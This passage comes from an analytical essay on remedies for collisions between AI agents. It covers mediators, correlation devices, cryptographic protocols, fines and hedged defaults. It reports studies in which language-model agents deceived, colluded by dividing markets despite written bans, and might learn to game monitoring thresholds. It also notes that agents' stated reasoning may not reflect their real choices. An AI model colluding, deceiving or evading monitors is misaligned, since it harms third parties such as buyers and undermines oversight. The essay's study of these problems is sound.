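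An error rate of 12–16% is low enough to be useful, but it matters when one wrong reading can cause a collision. The test was also quite easy in one respect, because the models had to predict behaviour against only one very simple opponent. A program that responds to its opponent's source code could be much harder to read. The models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can take each other's coins. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, each agent saw the other's previous program and wrote a new one, and the new programs played ten rounds. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped.

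The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents more but didn't substantially outscore them. Agents of every type generally earned the most against the cooperative ones, which lost a moderate amount to exploitation. Under simulated selection, the plain score-maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. Readable code therefore didn't ensure that cooperation would win.

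It isn't clear how much of the cooperation came from reading code, because the main experiments had no comparison in which the code was hidden. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, as the agents learned to respond to past behaviour. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple reciprocal rules, which can sustain cooperation in repeated play even when players can't read each other's programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite an earlier study in which transparent agents trained by reinforcement learning failed to reach cooperative equilibria.

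Neither game resembles the shared-job game. With ten stages of rewriting, agents in that game would have many chances to add a tie-break, but the two agents on the test server met only once.

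## Untrustworthy mediators and unwanted cooperation

The remedies that use a third party all assume that it does its job. At a minimum, a mediator has to be competent enough to send the messages and take the actions it is supposed to, and it has to treat the agents impartially, keep their secrets, and follow the plan it published. How much harm a failure does depends on whether the agents only receive recommendations from the mediator or let it decide for them.

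### What a bad mediator can do

Suppose a plain coin decides who claims in Chicken, but a fault independently flips each agent's message with some probability. An agent told to claim should obey if there is at most a 1/3 chance that the other was also told to claim. The chance reaches 1/3 when the fault flips about 21% of messages.

The best device for Chicken is more fragile, because an agent told to yield is indifferent between yielding and claiming. If the fault turns even a few recommendations to claim into recommendations to yield, an agent told to yield does better by claiming. But rare random flips in both directions do no harm, because they make it slightly less likely that the other agent was also told to yield.

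Huang, Kline and Man (2025), in *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium*, study correlation devices that make mistakes. They consider a sequence of faulty devices that issue every possible combination of recommendations with positive probability, and whose errors become ever rarer. A correlated equilibrium is "perfect" if it is the limit of such a sequence and the recommendations it uses are worth following under every device in the sequence. They prove that every finite game has such an equilibrium, and that it never recommends a weakly dominated action.

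This helps when agents might refuse to delegate because they expect others to refuse. Under the mutual-yield plan in the Prisoner's Dilemma, delegating weakly dominates claiming, so the equilibrium in which both agents refuse and claim isn't perfect. In the only perfect equilibrium, both agents delegate.

However, the definition requires only that the recommendations survive some pattern of small errors, not every pattern, so the best device for Chicken qualifies even though errors in one direction break it. Huang and colleagues also show that whether a correlated equilibrium qualifies depends only on which recommendations each agent might receive, not on how often it receives them. An operator therefore can't use the test to determine how large an error a device can tolerate. The test also doesn't cover errors in the actions that a mediator takes for delegators.

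Those errors have to be frequent before they remove the incentive to delegate. Suppose that a mediator running the mutual-yield plan in the Prisoner's Dilemma takes the wrong action for each delegator with probability ε. If both agents delegate, each expects 6 − 5ε. If only one delegates, the other expects 1 + 6ε from claiming. Delegating is therefore better as long as ε is below 5/11, or about 45%. However, a delegator can't correct the mediator's mistake, whereas an agent that wrongly receives a recommendation to claim might notice that the other job is already running and hold back.

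Bias is harder to resist. A recommender in Chicken can tell agent 1 to claim every time, and agent 2 will comply, as it does with the serial-number convention. But Dodis, Halevi and Rabin prove in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* that an agent obeying any recommendation from a correlated equilibrium expects at least its minmax payoff, the lowest payoff the other agent can hold it to. An agent that delegates its move has no such protection. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a biased mediator can claim for agent 1 and yield for agent 2, giving them payoffs of 7 and 0.

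Leaks matter more for recommendations. Suppose the best device for Chicken secretly shows agent 1 both recommendations. When the device tells both agents to yield, agent 1 claims instead. Its expected payoff rises from 5.25 to 5.75, while agent 2's falls to 3.25. Agent 2 can't do better even if it knows about the leak, because disobeying a recommendation to yield would now cause a collision.

A delegating mediator usually needs to keep less information secret, but Plan 2 depends on a hidden coin flip when only one agent delegates. In the shared-job game, an agent that could see the flip before acting would refuse to delegate, take the opposite role and get 4 instead of 2.46. If both agents refused to delegate, the mediator would not flip the coin.

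Finally, a mediator may not follow its published plan. The table shows the lowest payoff such a mediator can leave an agent with. The top row is an average, and the other two rows give the worst result in a single encounter.

| | Shared job | Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent follows recommendations and knows the device's true probabilities | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent believes false probabilities | 0 | 0 | 1 |
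| Agent delegates | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents claim no matter what a recommender tells them, so a dishonest one can't hurt them. This is also the game where delegation adds the most risk and the most benefit. In the other two games, a dishonest recommender can do as much damage in one encounter as a dishonest delegate, but agents can stop listening to a recommender as soon as they notice the collisions, while an agent that has delegated for a week can't withdraw until the week ends.

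An agent may still benefit from delegating to a mediator it hardly trusts. Suppose agent 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma thinks the mediator will either keep to the mutual-yield plan or exploit it for agent 1's benefit. Delegating gives agent 2 a payoff of 6 if the mediator keeps to the plan and 0 if it doesn't, while refusing gives 1. Agent 2 should therefore delegate if it thinks the mediator has at least a 1/6 chance of being honest.

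*When Does Mediation Work?*, a 2026 conference abstract by Brunetti, Ferreira and Tarroux, describes an experiment in which pairs bargained after a task where it was unclear whether effort or luck explained their results. Some pairs received a mediator's recommendation, others a mediator's view of what was fair, and others a combined recommendation from several mediators. None of these consistently made agreements more frequent, faster or fairer. Preliminary results suggest that mediation helped only those who trusted the mediator, especially when several mediators' views were combined. This doesn't show that making people trust a mediator would help, since more trusting people may be easier to bargain with.

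### Replacing the mediator with a protocol

Two agents that don't trust any third party can draw private recommendations themselves with the protocol of Dodis and colleagues. They start with a list of action pairs. For the best Chicken device, the list contains "both yield" twice and each agent claiming alone once. The protocol then works as follows:

1. Agent 1 shuffles the list, encrypts each action separately and sends the result to agent 2.
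2. Agent 2 picks an entry at random. It re-encrypts agent 1's action from that entry, so that agent 1 can't recognise which entry it came from, and sends it back.
3. Agent 1 decrypts this action, which is its own recommendation. It then reveals agent 2's action for every entry, in the shuffled order.
4. Agent 2 reads its recommendation from the entry it picked.

Agent 2 already knew the list, and the shuffle hides which of its actions is paired with which of agent 1's, so it learns only its own recommendation from the last step. Both agents also prove that they followed the rules, without revealing the shuffle or the choice.

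If one agent catches the other cheating, it holds the cheater to its minmax payoff. In Chicken, the punisher does this by claiming, and the threat is credible because the cheater's best reply is to yield, which gives the punisher 7. In some other games the threat is empty, but *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* gives a variant of the protocol that avoids empty threats for one class of correlated equilibria.

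The protocol can replace a recommender but not a delegating mediator. Dodis and colleagues point out that an agent caught cheating still chooses its own action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents could follow the protocol, draw a recommendation to yield, and then both claim.

Groups of agents can also replace a mediator by talking to each other, but they need enough honest members. Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern gave sufficient conditions in 2006, and *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* shows when such replacements stop working in general. In the table, *n* is the number of agents, *k* is the size of the largest coalition that might cheat, and *t* is the number of faulty agents. The last two columns give the smallest group that works when *k* = 1.

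| What the agents have | Condition | No faulty agents | One faulty agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private channels only | *n* > 3*k* + 3*t* | 4 | 7 |
| Known payoffs and a way to punish | *n* > 2*k* + 3*t* | 3 | 6 |
| A way to broadcast to everyone | *n* > 2*k* + 2*t* | 3 | 5 |
| Cryptography | *n* > *k* + 3*t* | 2 | 5 |
| Cryptography and a public-key infrastructure | *n* > *k* + *t* | 2 | 3 |

The last three rows allow agents a very small gain from cheating. A public-key infrastructure certifies which cryptographic key belongs to which agent. According to *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, relying on one moves the trust from the mediator to the infrastructure.

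The top row is the most useful to an operator without a diagnosis. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) notes that the agents don't need to know each other's payoffs. But the top row requires at least four agents, and the test server has only two. A larger group may not help if all its members are copies of one model, since a single flaw could make them all faulty at once.

A smart contract, a program that runs publicly on a blockchain, can do more because it can hold money. In *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts*, Hubáček and Yeo have each agent pay a deposit before the contract publicly draws a joint action. After playing, each agent reports whether the other followed the draw, and the contract destroys the deposit of any agent reported for disobeying. The method works in any two-player game for draws from efficient outcomes, so it can support mutual yielding in both Chicken and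 the Prisoner's Dilemma. Their formula gives a deposit of 2 in each game, which is the same size as the fine, but the agents agree to the deposit in advance.

The contract can't observe what the agents did, so it relies on their reports. An agent's report never affects its own deposit, so an agent loses nothing by filing a false report and can threaten to file one to extort money. Hubáček and Yeo prove that their protocol is safe from a particular kind of extortion if every outcome it draws pays both agents equally and neither agent has funds beyond its deposit. Draws that pay the agents unequally, such as one agent claiming in Chicken, are not safe.

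Another proposal, so far untested, is to run a language model as the mediator inside a trusted execution environment, which is secure hardware that hides data even from the machine's owner and lets others verify which code is running. Agents could describe their positions in ordinary language and learn only whether a deal was possible. The hardware would help keep those positions secret and let agents verify that nobody had swapped the model, but they couldn't use it to verify that the model was competent or impartial. An agent might also be able to manipulate the model through its messages.

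None of these substitutes provides a good plan. Dodis and colleagues start from a given list of outcomes, and Hubáček and Yeo from a given probability distribution. If the operator has misdiagnosed the game, the agents may securely carry out the wrong plan.

### When agents should compete

Agents sometimes cause problems by cooperating too well, which Hammond and colleagues call collusion. The term usually refers to secret cooperation at someone else's expense, but they note that AI systems might collude without any developer intending it. Even agents with the same objective can collude, if others have reason to oppose that objective.

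Suppose the two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma set prices for competing sellers, so that Claim means undercutting the other seller and Yield means keeping the price high. Each seller gets 1 if both undercut and 6 if both keep prices high, so mutual yielding gains the sellers 10 in total. Suppose it also leaves buyers 12 worse off in total. Mutual undercutting then looks like a conflict in need of a remedy if only the agents' payoffs are counted, but the remedy would harm buyers more than it helped the sellers.

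The remedies that worked best in the Prisoner's Dilemma do harm when the agents are competing sellers. A fine on claiming punishes price cuts, and a mediator with the mutual-yield plan runs a cartel. A correlation device does no harm in a single encounter, because each seller would undercut the other whatever the device recommended. But sellers that meet every day have a reason to avoid a price war, so the device's recommendations might help them keep prices high.

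Language models can restrict competition even without a mediator. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, simulated a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms run by language models sold the same two products. They could see past results but could not exchange messages. They could collude by dividing the market, with each specialising in one product.

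The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in both same-model and mixed pairs, with 90 runs under each set of rules. They scored each run from 0 to 4 according to how much more specialised and concentrated production was than in the Nash equilibrium. Without rules against collusion, the average score was 3.10, and 50% of runs reached the highest level. Adding a written ban on collusion to the prompts lowered these figures only to 3.02 and 44.4%. Pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with the ban than without it.

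A shared intermediary could make this easier by collecting information that the competitors wouldn't otherwise have. US authorities have accused the software company RealPage of playing this role for landlords, who receive daily recommendations from its software. ProPublica reports that prosecutors said the software enabled landlords to compete less and raise rents. In November 2025, RealPage agreed to a settlement with the Justice Department that, according to Fortune (2025), did not require it to pay damages or admit wrongdoing. A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

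Renters have also sued. Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell* reports that in October 2026 a judge approved settlements totalling about $360 million with 41 landlords and property managers, who deny wrongdoing. The settlements don't cover RealPage, and the case against it continues. *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks* (Beck, 2026) mentions a possible further settlement.

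If the allegations are right, the software may have served the landlords well at their tenants' expense. Making a mediator more trustworthy to the agents that use it therefore doesn't protect anyone else, and could make matters worse by helping a cartel hold together.

### How far published plans and audits help

One safeguard is to make the mediator publish its plan and let outsiders audit its actions. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested something similar in a market with no shared mediator. They published rules and penalties, and used a program to monitor market data for signs of collusion. The program could warn a firm, fine it 35% to 100% of a round's profit, or suspend it from the market. It kept a permanent log but never changed a firm's production decisions. The average collusion score fell to 1.82, and the share of runs at the highest level fell to 5.6%.

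The rules rely on deterrence. Colluding doesn't pay if the chance of detection times the penalty is at least as large as the profit. In the pricing example, each seller gains 5 by colluding, so if an auditor catches collusion a quarter of the time, the penalty has to be at least 20.

The large drop in the score probably overstates how well this would work elsewhere. The monitoring program looked for concentration and specialisation, the same signs the researchers used to measure collusion, so firms might have learned to avoid those signs and colluded in other ways. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds. Total profits did fall by 16%, but fines may explain part of this. The program also had to intervene in 81 of the 90 runs, so announcing the rules was rarely enough.

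Reading a mediator's plan might not be enough either. "Yield for both agents if both delegate" prevents crashes on a shared server, but in a market the same plan fixes prices. An auditor also has to know who else the agents' choices affect. Finding this out is also a kind of diagnosis, but it is often easier than working out the agents' payoffs, because an operator usually knows whether the agents' principals are competitors. A mediator that has learned its behaviour is harder to audit, since it may not have a plan that anyone can read.

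Secrecy also makes auditing harder. An operator can keep a device's recommendations private until the agents have acted, then give an auditor the full record. If the agents use the protocol of Dodis and colleagues instead, neither has a full record, so an auditor would need information from both.

The RealPage settlement relies partly on a court-appointed monitor, but it also restricts the software itself. According to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, any nonpublic data the company uses to train its models must be at least 12 months old. The company must also remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned prices between competitors. PolicyRisk's summary adds that landlords must be able to override recommended prices and must set their own limits for any feature that accepts prices automatically. This should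 make it harder for the software to go from recommending prices to setting them for every landlord.

Restrictions on data could prevent useful mediation too. A confidential mediator can settle a dispute between rival companies' agents only if it may receive information that the companies would not share with each other. A rule that prohibits all such reports removes the mediator's advantage over direct talk.

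## Whether a hedged remedy should be the default

An operator could adopt one rule for every collision with an unknown cause: install a hedged remedy, meaning one that should do tolerably well whichever diagnosis is true. The argument for this rule has five premises:

1. A wrong specific remedy costs more than the hedged remedy forgoes.
2. The operator can't learn the type of failure in time.
3. The hedged remedy helps under every diagnosis still in play.
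4. Someone can install it at an acceptable cost.
5. It doesn't hide the cause or make it worse.

Manski defends this general approach for public policy. Scientists often pick one hypothesis from several that fit the data, usually the simplest, and he knows of no serious reason to think simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. He blames much of this false certainty on incentives, since researchers get more credit for strong findings and the public wants clear recommendations. An operator who has to explain a crash to a principal is under similar pressure to name a cause.

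Hammond and colleagues mostly sort remedies by diagnosis. For miscoordination, they suggest research on communication, conventions and predicting what other agents will do. For conflict, their suggestions include ways for agents to reward or penalise each other and ways to establish trust. But they also list risk factors that can lead to either failure. For example, private information can cause miscoordination between agents with the same goal and conflict between agents with different goals. Revealing that information might therefore help even when the cause of a failure is unknown, although doing so made trading worse for several models in the auctions run by Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues.

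### What a hedge costs and what it protects against

The table compares four single remedies and one combination with doing nothing. The recommendation device is the compromise that agents will obey in both the shared-job game and Chicken. Plan 1 is a mediator that tosses a coin to decide which of two delegating agents claims. Plan 2 does this 8/13 of the time and otherwise has both yield. Regret is the shortfall from the best joint payoffs, which are 4, 6 and 6. The last two columns give expected payoffs after one collision, starting from equal priors or from the 80% prior on the shared-job game used earlier for agents with one owner.

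| Remedy | Shared job | Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma | Largest regret | Expected payoff, equal priors | Expected payoff, one owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4.67 | 1 | 5 | 1.48 | 1.77 |
| Recommendation device | 3.45 | 4.70 | 1 | 5 | 1.75 | 2.71 |
| Plan 1 | 4 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.67 | 3.86 |
| Plan 2 | 2.46 | 5.08 | 4.46 | 1.54 | 4.14 | 3.20 |
| Fine of 2 on claiming | 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5.08 | 2.79 |
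| Fine for 5/11 of pairs, Plan 1 for the rest | 2.64 | 5.18 | 4.64 | 1.36 | 4.31 | 3.37 |

Plan 2 has the smallest maximum regret of the single remedies. The premise about losses is therefore true in the worst case, because a fine in the wrong game forgoes 3 while Plan 2 never forgoes more than 1.54. But the premise is false on average, because the fine yields 5.08 and Plan 2 yields 4.14 under the probabilities inferred from one collision and equal priors (9/49, 4/49 and 36/49). The fine goes wrong only in the shared-job game, which has an 18% chance, while Plan 2 gives something up in every game.

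Changing the probabilities doesn't make Plan 2 the best choice. Suppose only the shared-job game and the Prisoner's Dilemma are possible. Plan 1 has a higher expected payoff than the fine if the probability of the shared-job game is above 5/11, or about 45%. Plan 2 beats the fine only if that probability is above 51%, and beats Plan 1 only if it is below 38%, so at least one of the fine and Plan 1 is always better than Plan 2.

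The best argument for a hedged default is that the operator may not know what probability to use. In the two-game case, the probability of the shared-job game after one collision is 20% if the games started out equally likely. It is 67% if the agents have one owner and the shared-job game started out eight times as likely as the other. An operator who can't choose between these figures can still compare how far each remedy's expected payoff might fall below that of the best choice. The shortfall could be 1.17 for the fine, 1.40 for Plan 1 and 0.94 for Plan 2. Plan 2 is therefore a sensible choice when the plausible probabilities lie on both sides of 5/11 and the operator has to give every pair the same remedy.

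An operator with many pairs can do better by splitting them between the fine and Plan 1. The best shares follow the same rule as the earlier split between the fine and the convention, and *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the largest regret that remains. If *M*₁ is the most by which Plan 1 beats the fine, and *M*₂ is the most by which the fine beats Plan 1, the mixture's largest regret is

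*M*₁*M*₂/(*M*₁ + *M*₂) = (3 × 2.5)/(3 + 2.5) ≈ 1.36.

If the operator has to choose one of the two for everyone, it can limit the largest regret only to the smaller of *M*₁ and *M*₂, which is 2.5.

As the table shows, the mixture also gives a higher payoff than Plan 2 in each of the three games. An operator who can fine agents and run a mediator therefore has no reason to use Plan 2 for a large group of pairs. For a single pair, the operator could draw the remedy at random with the same probabilities, but the pair would get the full consequences of whichever remedy was drawn. In the shared-job game, the fine would be drawn 5/11 of the time, and each agent would then get 3 less than the best payoff. Plan 2 also randomises, but separately in each encounter, so a pair that meets often gets close to the average payoff.

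### When to diagnose first

Knowing the game would let the operator use Plan 1 in the shared-job game and the fine in the other two, which gives the best joint payoff in each. After one collision with equal priors, this would raise the expected payoff from 5.08 to 5.63, or from 3.86 to 4.71 if the agents have one owner. A full diagnosis therefore adds 0.55 or 0.86 per agent in every later encounter, and the total gain can be large if the agents meet often.

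The operator may not need a full diagnosis. The fine is the best remedy in both Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, so an operator who can impose it gains nothing by distinguishing them and only needs to know whether the agents are in the shared-job game. Im and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about payoff errors within one game: more information helps only if the uncertainty limits the best achievable outcome. An operator who can only issue recommendations does need to distinguish Chicken from the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a correlation device helps only in Chicken.

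Learning whether the agents share a principal could be enough to choose a remedy. Hammond and colleagues think that agents are perhaps most likely to have a common interest when a single principal deploys them to solve a task together. Suppose that the operator starts from equal priors, sees one collision and then learns that the agents share a principal. The operator should switch from the fine to Plan 1 if a shared principal is at least 3.6 times as common among pairs in the shared-job game as among other pairs. Checking who deployed the agents might take a few minutes, so it would be hard to justify installing a mediator without checking first. This evidence can mislead, as it could for the agents with a shared pool of credits that Reid and colleagues describe, but it doesn't have to be conclusive to change the decision.

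*GT-HarmBench* provides some evidence on how much describing the agents' interests helps diagnosis. Its researchers used GPT-5.1 to pick out 604 entries in a database of AI risks that it judged to involve strategic interaction. GPT-5.1 matched each entry to about three types of game on average, and wrote a detailed scenario for each match that set out what each side stood to gain or lose. Two people read 30 of the scenarios without seeing payoff numbers, and agreed on the type of game in 26. The result probably makes diagnosis look too easy, because the researchers had already discarded scenarios that were easy to confuse with another game. Still, a few sentences about what each side wants may resolve an ambiguity when even a long log of actions can't.

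When the evidence is harder to get, the operator has the same problem as a doctor who can treat a patient now, order a test or do nothing. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) divides the probability of disease into three ranges. The doctor should withhold treatment below a "testing" threshold, treat without testing above a "test-treatment" threshold, and test and act on the result between the two.

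de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give formulas for these thresholds in a review of decisions about treating tuberculosis. Let *B* be the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Without a test, the doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above *H*/(*H* + *B*). Now suppose there is a test that detects the disease with probability *Se* when it is present, and correctly rules it out with probability *Sp* when it is absent. The thresholds are

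testing threshold = (1 − *Sp*)*H*/[(1 − *Sp*)*H* + *Se* × *B*],

test-treatment threshold = *Sp* × *H*/[*Sp* × *H* + (1 − *Se*)*B*].

In the two-game case, the Prisoner's Dilemma corresponds to the disease, the fine to the treatment, and Plan 1 to the alternative, so *B* is 2.5 and *H* is 3. Without a test, the operator should impose the fine if the probability of the Prisoner's Dilemma is above 6/11, which matches the 5/11 threshold for the shared-job game. If an investigation costs nothing and gives the right answer 90% of the time in either game, it is worthwhile when the probability of the Prisoner's Dilemma is between 12% and 92%.

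After one collision and with equal priors, that probability is 80%. Investigating raises the expected payoff from 5.00 to 5.34 per encounter, so an investigation that takes 10 from each agent's payoff is worthwhile only if the agents will meet at least 30 more times or so. If they will meet only 20 more times, the loss is 0.5 per encounter and the range shrinks to 31–75%. Since 80% is outside that range, the operator should impose the fine without investigating. The premise that there is no time for a diagnosis is therefore most plausible for agents that meet only a few times, or whose next collision would do irreversible damage.

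Doctors also act on weaker evidence when waiting is dangerous. In one of the studies that de Rooij and colleagues review, doctors assessed hypothetical patients with HIV who might have tuberculosis. For hospital patients with possible lung disease, treatment became worthwhile at an estimated probability of about 80% if the patient was stable and 3.4% if unstable. Urgency can justify acting on weaker evidence, but it doesn't necessarily justify hedging. If the chance of the Prisoner's Dilemma is 80%, the fine has an expected payoff of 5.00 and Plan 2 has 4.06, so the fine is also the better stopgap on average.

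Operators may still prefer a hedge because they worry about doing harm themselves. For one common form of tuberculosis, the calculated treatment threshold is about a 2–3% chance of disease, but most doctors say they wouldn't treat below 20–50%. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that doctors give more weight to a death caused by unnecessary treatment than to one caused by withholding treatment. An operator might similarly feel worse about fining a healthy team than about leaving two rivals to collide. This may be a defensible value judgement, but the operator should include it openly in the payoffs.

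The thresholds may also understate the value of investigating. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, argues that they lead to too little testing because they treat every result as a yes or no. Many tests have graded results, and the best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was before the test. Evidence about agents is often graded too. For example, an operator can measure how often an agent disobeys recommendations. If the agents are already known to share an owner, the operator should require a higher rate of disobedience before imposing a fine.

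Sharing a diagnosis with the agents can change how they behave. When *GT-HarmBench* added explicit payoffs to its stories of conflict, the share of choices with the best total payoff fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. When it showed only the payoffs, without the stories, the models chose defection, the equilibrium action, in 91% of the Prisoner's Dilemma games. An operator who works out the payoffs and puts them in the prompt may therefore cause the defection the diagnosis was meant to prevent.

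### Whether one remedy helps in every case

Only Plan 2 and the mixture in the table raise average payoffs in all three games, compared with doing nothing. But the table's figures rest on the assumption that the agents maximise their payoffs and understand the remedy, and language models may do neither.

*GT-HarmBench* comes close to testing a common default because it applies the same five remedies to all its types of game: non-binding messages, binding contracts, contracts with penalties, side payments, and a trusted third party that privately recommends actions. The benchmark calls this third party a "mediator", but it cannot act for anyone, so it is a correlation device. The benchmark scored six models on how often they achieved the highest total payoff. Without a remedy, the average score was 0.62. Contracts raised it by 0.03, and private recommendations raised it by 0.31.

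Despite these average gains, both remedies did harm in Chicken, where contracts raised the rate of mutual crashes from 6% to 38% and messages raised it to 26%. When told that the other side would swerve, the models often went straight. An operator who knew only that both remedies improved the overall score could make things much worse for agents in Chicken. This is strong evidence against choosing a default by its average effect, even when the average covers both miscoordination and conflict.

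The success of recommendations is surprising because payoff-maximising agents should ignore them in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which accounts for almost a third of the scenarios. If every scenario counts equally, an overall score of 0.93 requires the models to have cooperated in at least about 78% of the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios. They seem to have cooperated because of the recommendation, even though defecting would have given them a higher payoff.

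This makes a recommendation device look like a better default than the theory suggests, but I wouldn't rely on it yet. The researchers added each remedy as a passage in the prompt, and the models were advising someone else rather than acting for themselves. The models had also seen high-stakes stories, which seem to encourage cooperation. Models told to maximise their own points, like those Tewolde and colleagues tested, might ignore recommendations.

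A more basic problem is that the agents may have failed because they lack skill. A remedy that relies on agents recognising that delegation is worthwhile may fail those that most need help, such as GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which often didn't delegate. An operator who suspects incompetence could delegate on the agents' behalf, but that removes the protection of the right to refuse.

### What a fine or a mediator requires

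The fine has the highest expected payoff after one collision partly because the table assumes that someone can impose it. That person must have authority over both agents and be able to see who claimed, which may be difficult if the crash destroyed the records. The agents must also care about the penalty, since taking points from an agent that wasn't trained or instructed to value them wouldn't change its behavior.

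Detection also has to be fairly reliable. Claiming gains an agent 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a fine of 2 deters it only if the operator catches more than half of all claims. If the operator catches 40%, both agents still claim, and each expects 0.2 after fines instead of the 1 it would get with no remedy. The largest regret then rises from 3 to 5.8.

A common principal may be best placed to fine both agents. But agents that share a principal are more likely to be in the shared-job game, where the fine does harm. The fine is safer when it comes from someone like a server's owner, who can charge both agents even though they work for different customers.

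A mediator doesn't need the power to punish, but the agents have to trust it with their decisions and delegate to the same one. Among the remedies in the table that don't need a punisher, Plan 2 has the smallest maximum regret. After one collision, though, the mutual-yield plan has a higher expected payoff, at 4.90. Plan 2 improves on doing nothing by only 0.46 in the shared-job game and 0.41 in Chicken. If running the mediator lowers each agent's payoff by more than 0.41 per encounter, Plan 2 no longer helps in every game.

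The recommendation device is probably the cheapest to install, because it needs only a random number generator, private channels and a published set of probabilities. But it gains only 0.04 in Chicken and nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so even a very small running cost could make it worse than doing nothing in two of the three games. The main reason to use it is that the operator can learn from it.

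### What the response to a remedy reveals

A hedge needs a review date because it can stop collisions without removing their cause. Under Plan 2, two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma stop colliding, but each would still gain by claiming if it could, so they would collide again if the mediator went offline. The operator might also stop looking for the cause once the collisions stop. After 100 encounters, each of the two agents would be about 154 worse off under Plan 2 than under a fine that works.

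Plan 2 also makes the log of actions less informative. When both agents delegate, the mediator chooses their actions with the same probabilities in all three games, so the log can't help to distinguish the games. A refusal to delegate doesn't help much either, because delegation by both agents is an equilibrium in every game, so a refusal is more likely to indicate distrust or confusion.

The operator can learn more by checking what happened to the jobs. The original log had no case in which an agent yielded, but under Plan 2 at least one agent yields in every encounter. If both yield and nothing runs, the agents are in the shared-job game. If one yields to a claimer, the operator can see whether there was only one job to do, whether the yielder's job ran on leftover capacity as in Chicken, or whether that job was lost as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This would be harder in a negotiation, because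 the operator could see the deal without knowing what it was worth to either side.

A recommendation device gives the operator different evidence because the agents still choose for themselves. If they maximise their payoffs and trust the device, following it suggests that the failure came from a problem of choosing among equilibria, while ignoring a recommendation to yield suggests that it came from a dominant strategy. The compromise device always tells at least one agent to yield, so one encounter between such agents is enough to distinguish the two causes.

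With equal priors after one collision, using the device for one encounter instead of the fine lowers each agent's payoff by 3.33 on average, mainly because agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma collide again. If the agents ignore the device, the operator imposes the fine. If they follow it, the shared-job game has a probability of 69% and Chicken 31%, and a plain coin then has an expected payoff of 4.15, compared with 2.54 for the fine. Using the device first raises the expected payoff in each later encounter from 5.08 to 5.51, which makes up for the initial loss after eight more encounters. The operator also doesn't need a mediator if the agents follow the device, because the plain coin yields as high a payoff as Plan 1 in both remaining games.

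Real agents don't always follow their incentives. The subjects in Duffy and Feltovich's experiment ignored 22% of the plain coin's recommendations to yield, although following them was a correlated equilibrium. Some language models also cooperate when defecting would give them a higher payoff. The table shows how the probability that the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, which starts at 73%, changes after one recommendation to yield, if agents in the other two games ignore 22% of such recommendations.

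| What the agent does when told to yield | If agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma always claim | If they claim half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 93% | 86% |
| Yields | 0% | 64% |

Disobedience is useful evidence in either case. Obedience is much weaker evidence if the agents may be cooperative by temperament. A single obeyed recommendation then lowers the probability only from 73% to 64%. Five in a row would lower it to about 23%, but only if the agent decides afresh each time. If the agent has a fixed habit of obeying, the operator learns nothing new after the first.

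Follow-up tests can help separate dominance from distrust and lack of skill. To check for distrust, the operator can show the agent that the other agent has already claimed. In Chicken or the shared-job game, an agent that had ignored the device because it doubted the other agent should now yield, while an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma should still claim. Cason and Sharma similarly paired people with robots that always followed recommendations.

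The operator can check for lack of skill by giving the agent an easy problem with no conflict. *GT-HarmBench* includes 28 such scenarios as a sanity check. Thirteen of the 15 models tested chose the best action every time, and the other two did so 96% of the time. An agent that fails such a test may be ignoring recommendations because it doesn't understand them, in which case a fine would punish it for a mistake it can't correct. Passing the test is less informative, because the same models often failed in harder coordination games.

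The operator can also read the agents' reasoning, if it is available. *GT-HarmBench* classified 12,255 reasoning traces from four models and found that arguments about maximising one's own payoff were much more common when the outcome was bad for the group. Such traces might show whether an agent claimed because claiming always gives a higher payoff or because it expected the other agent to disobey. But an agent's stated reasons may not be what caused its choice, so they are best used to decide which follow-up test to run.
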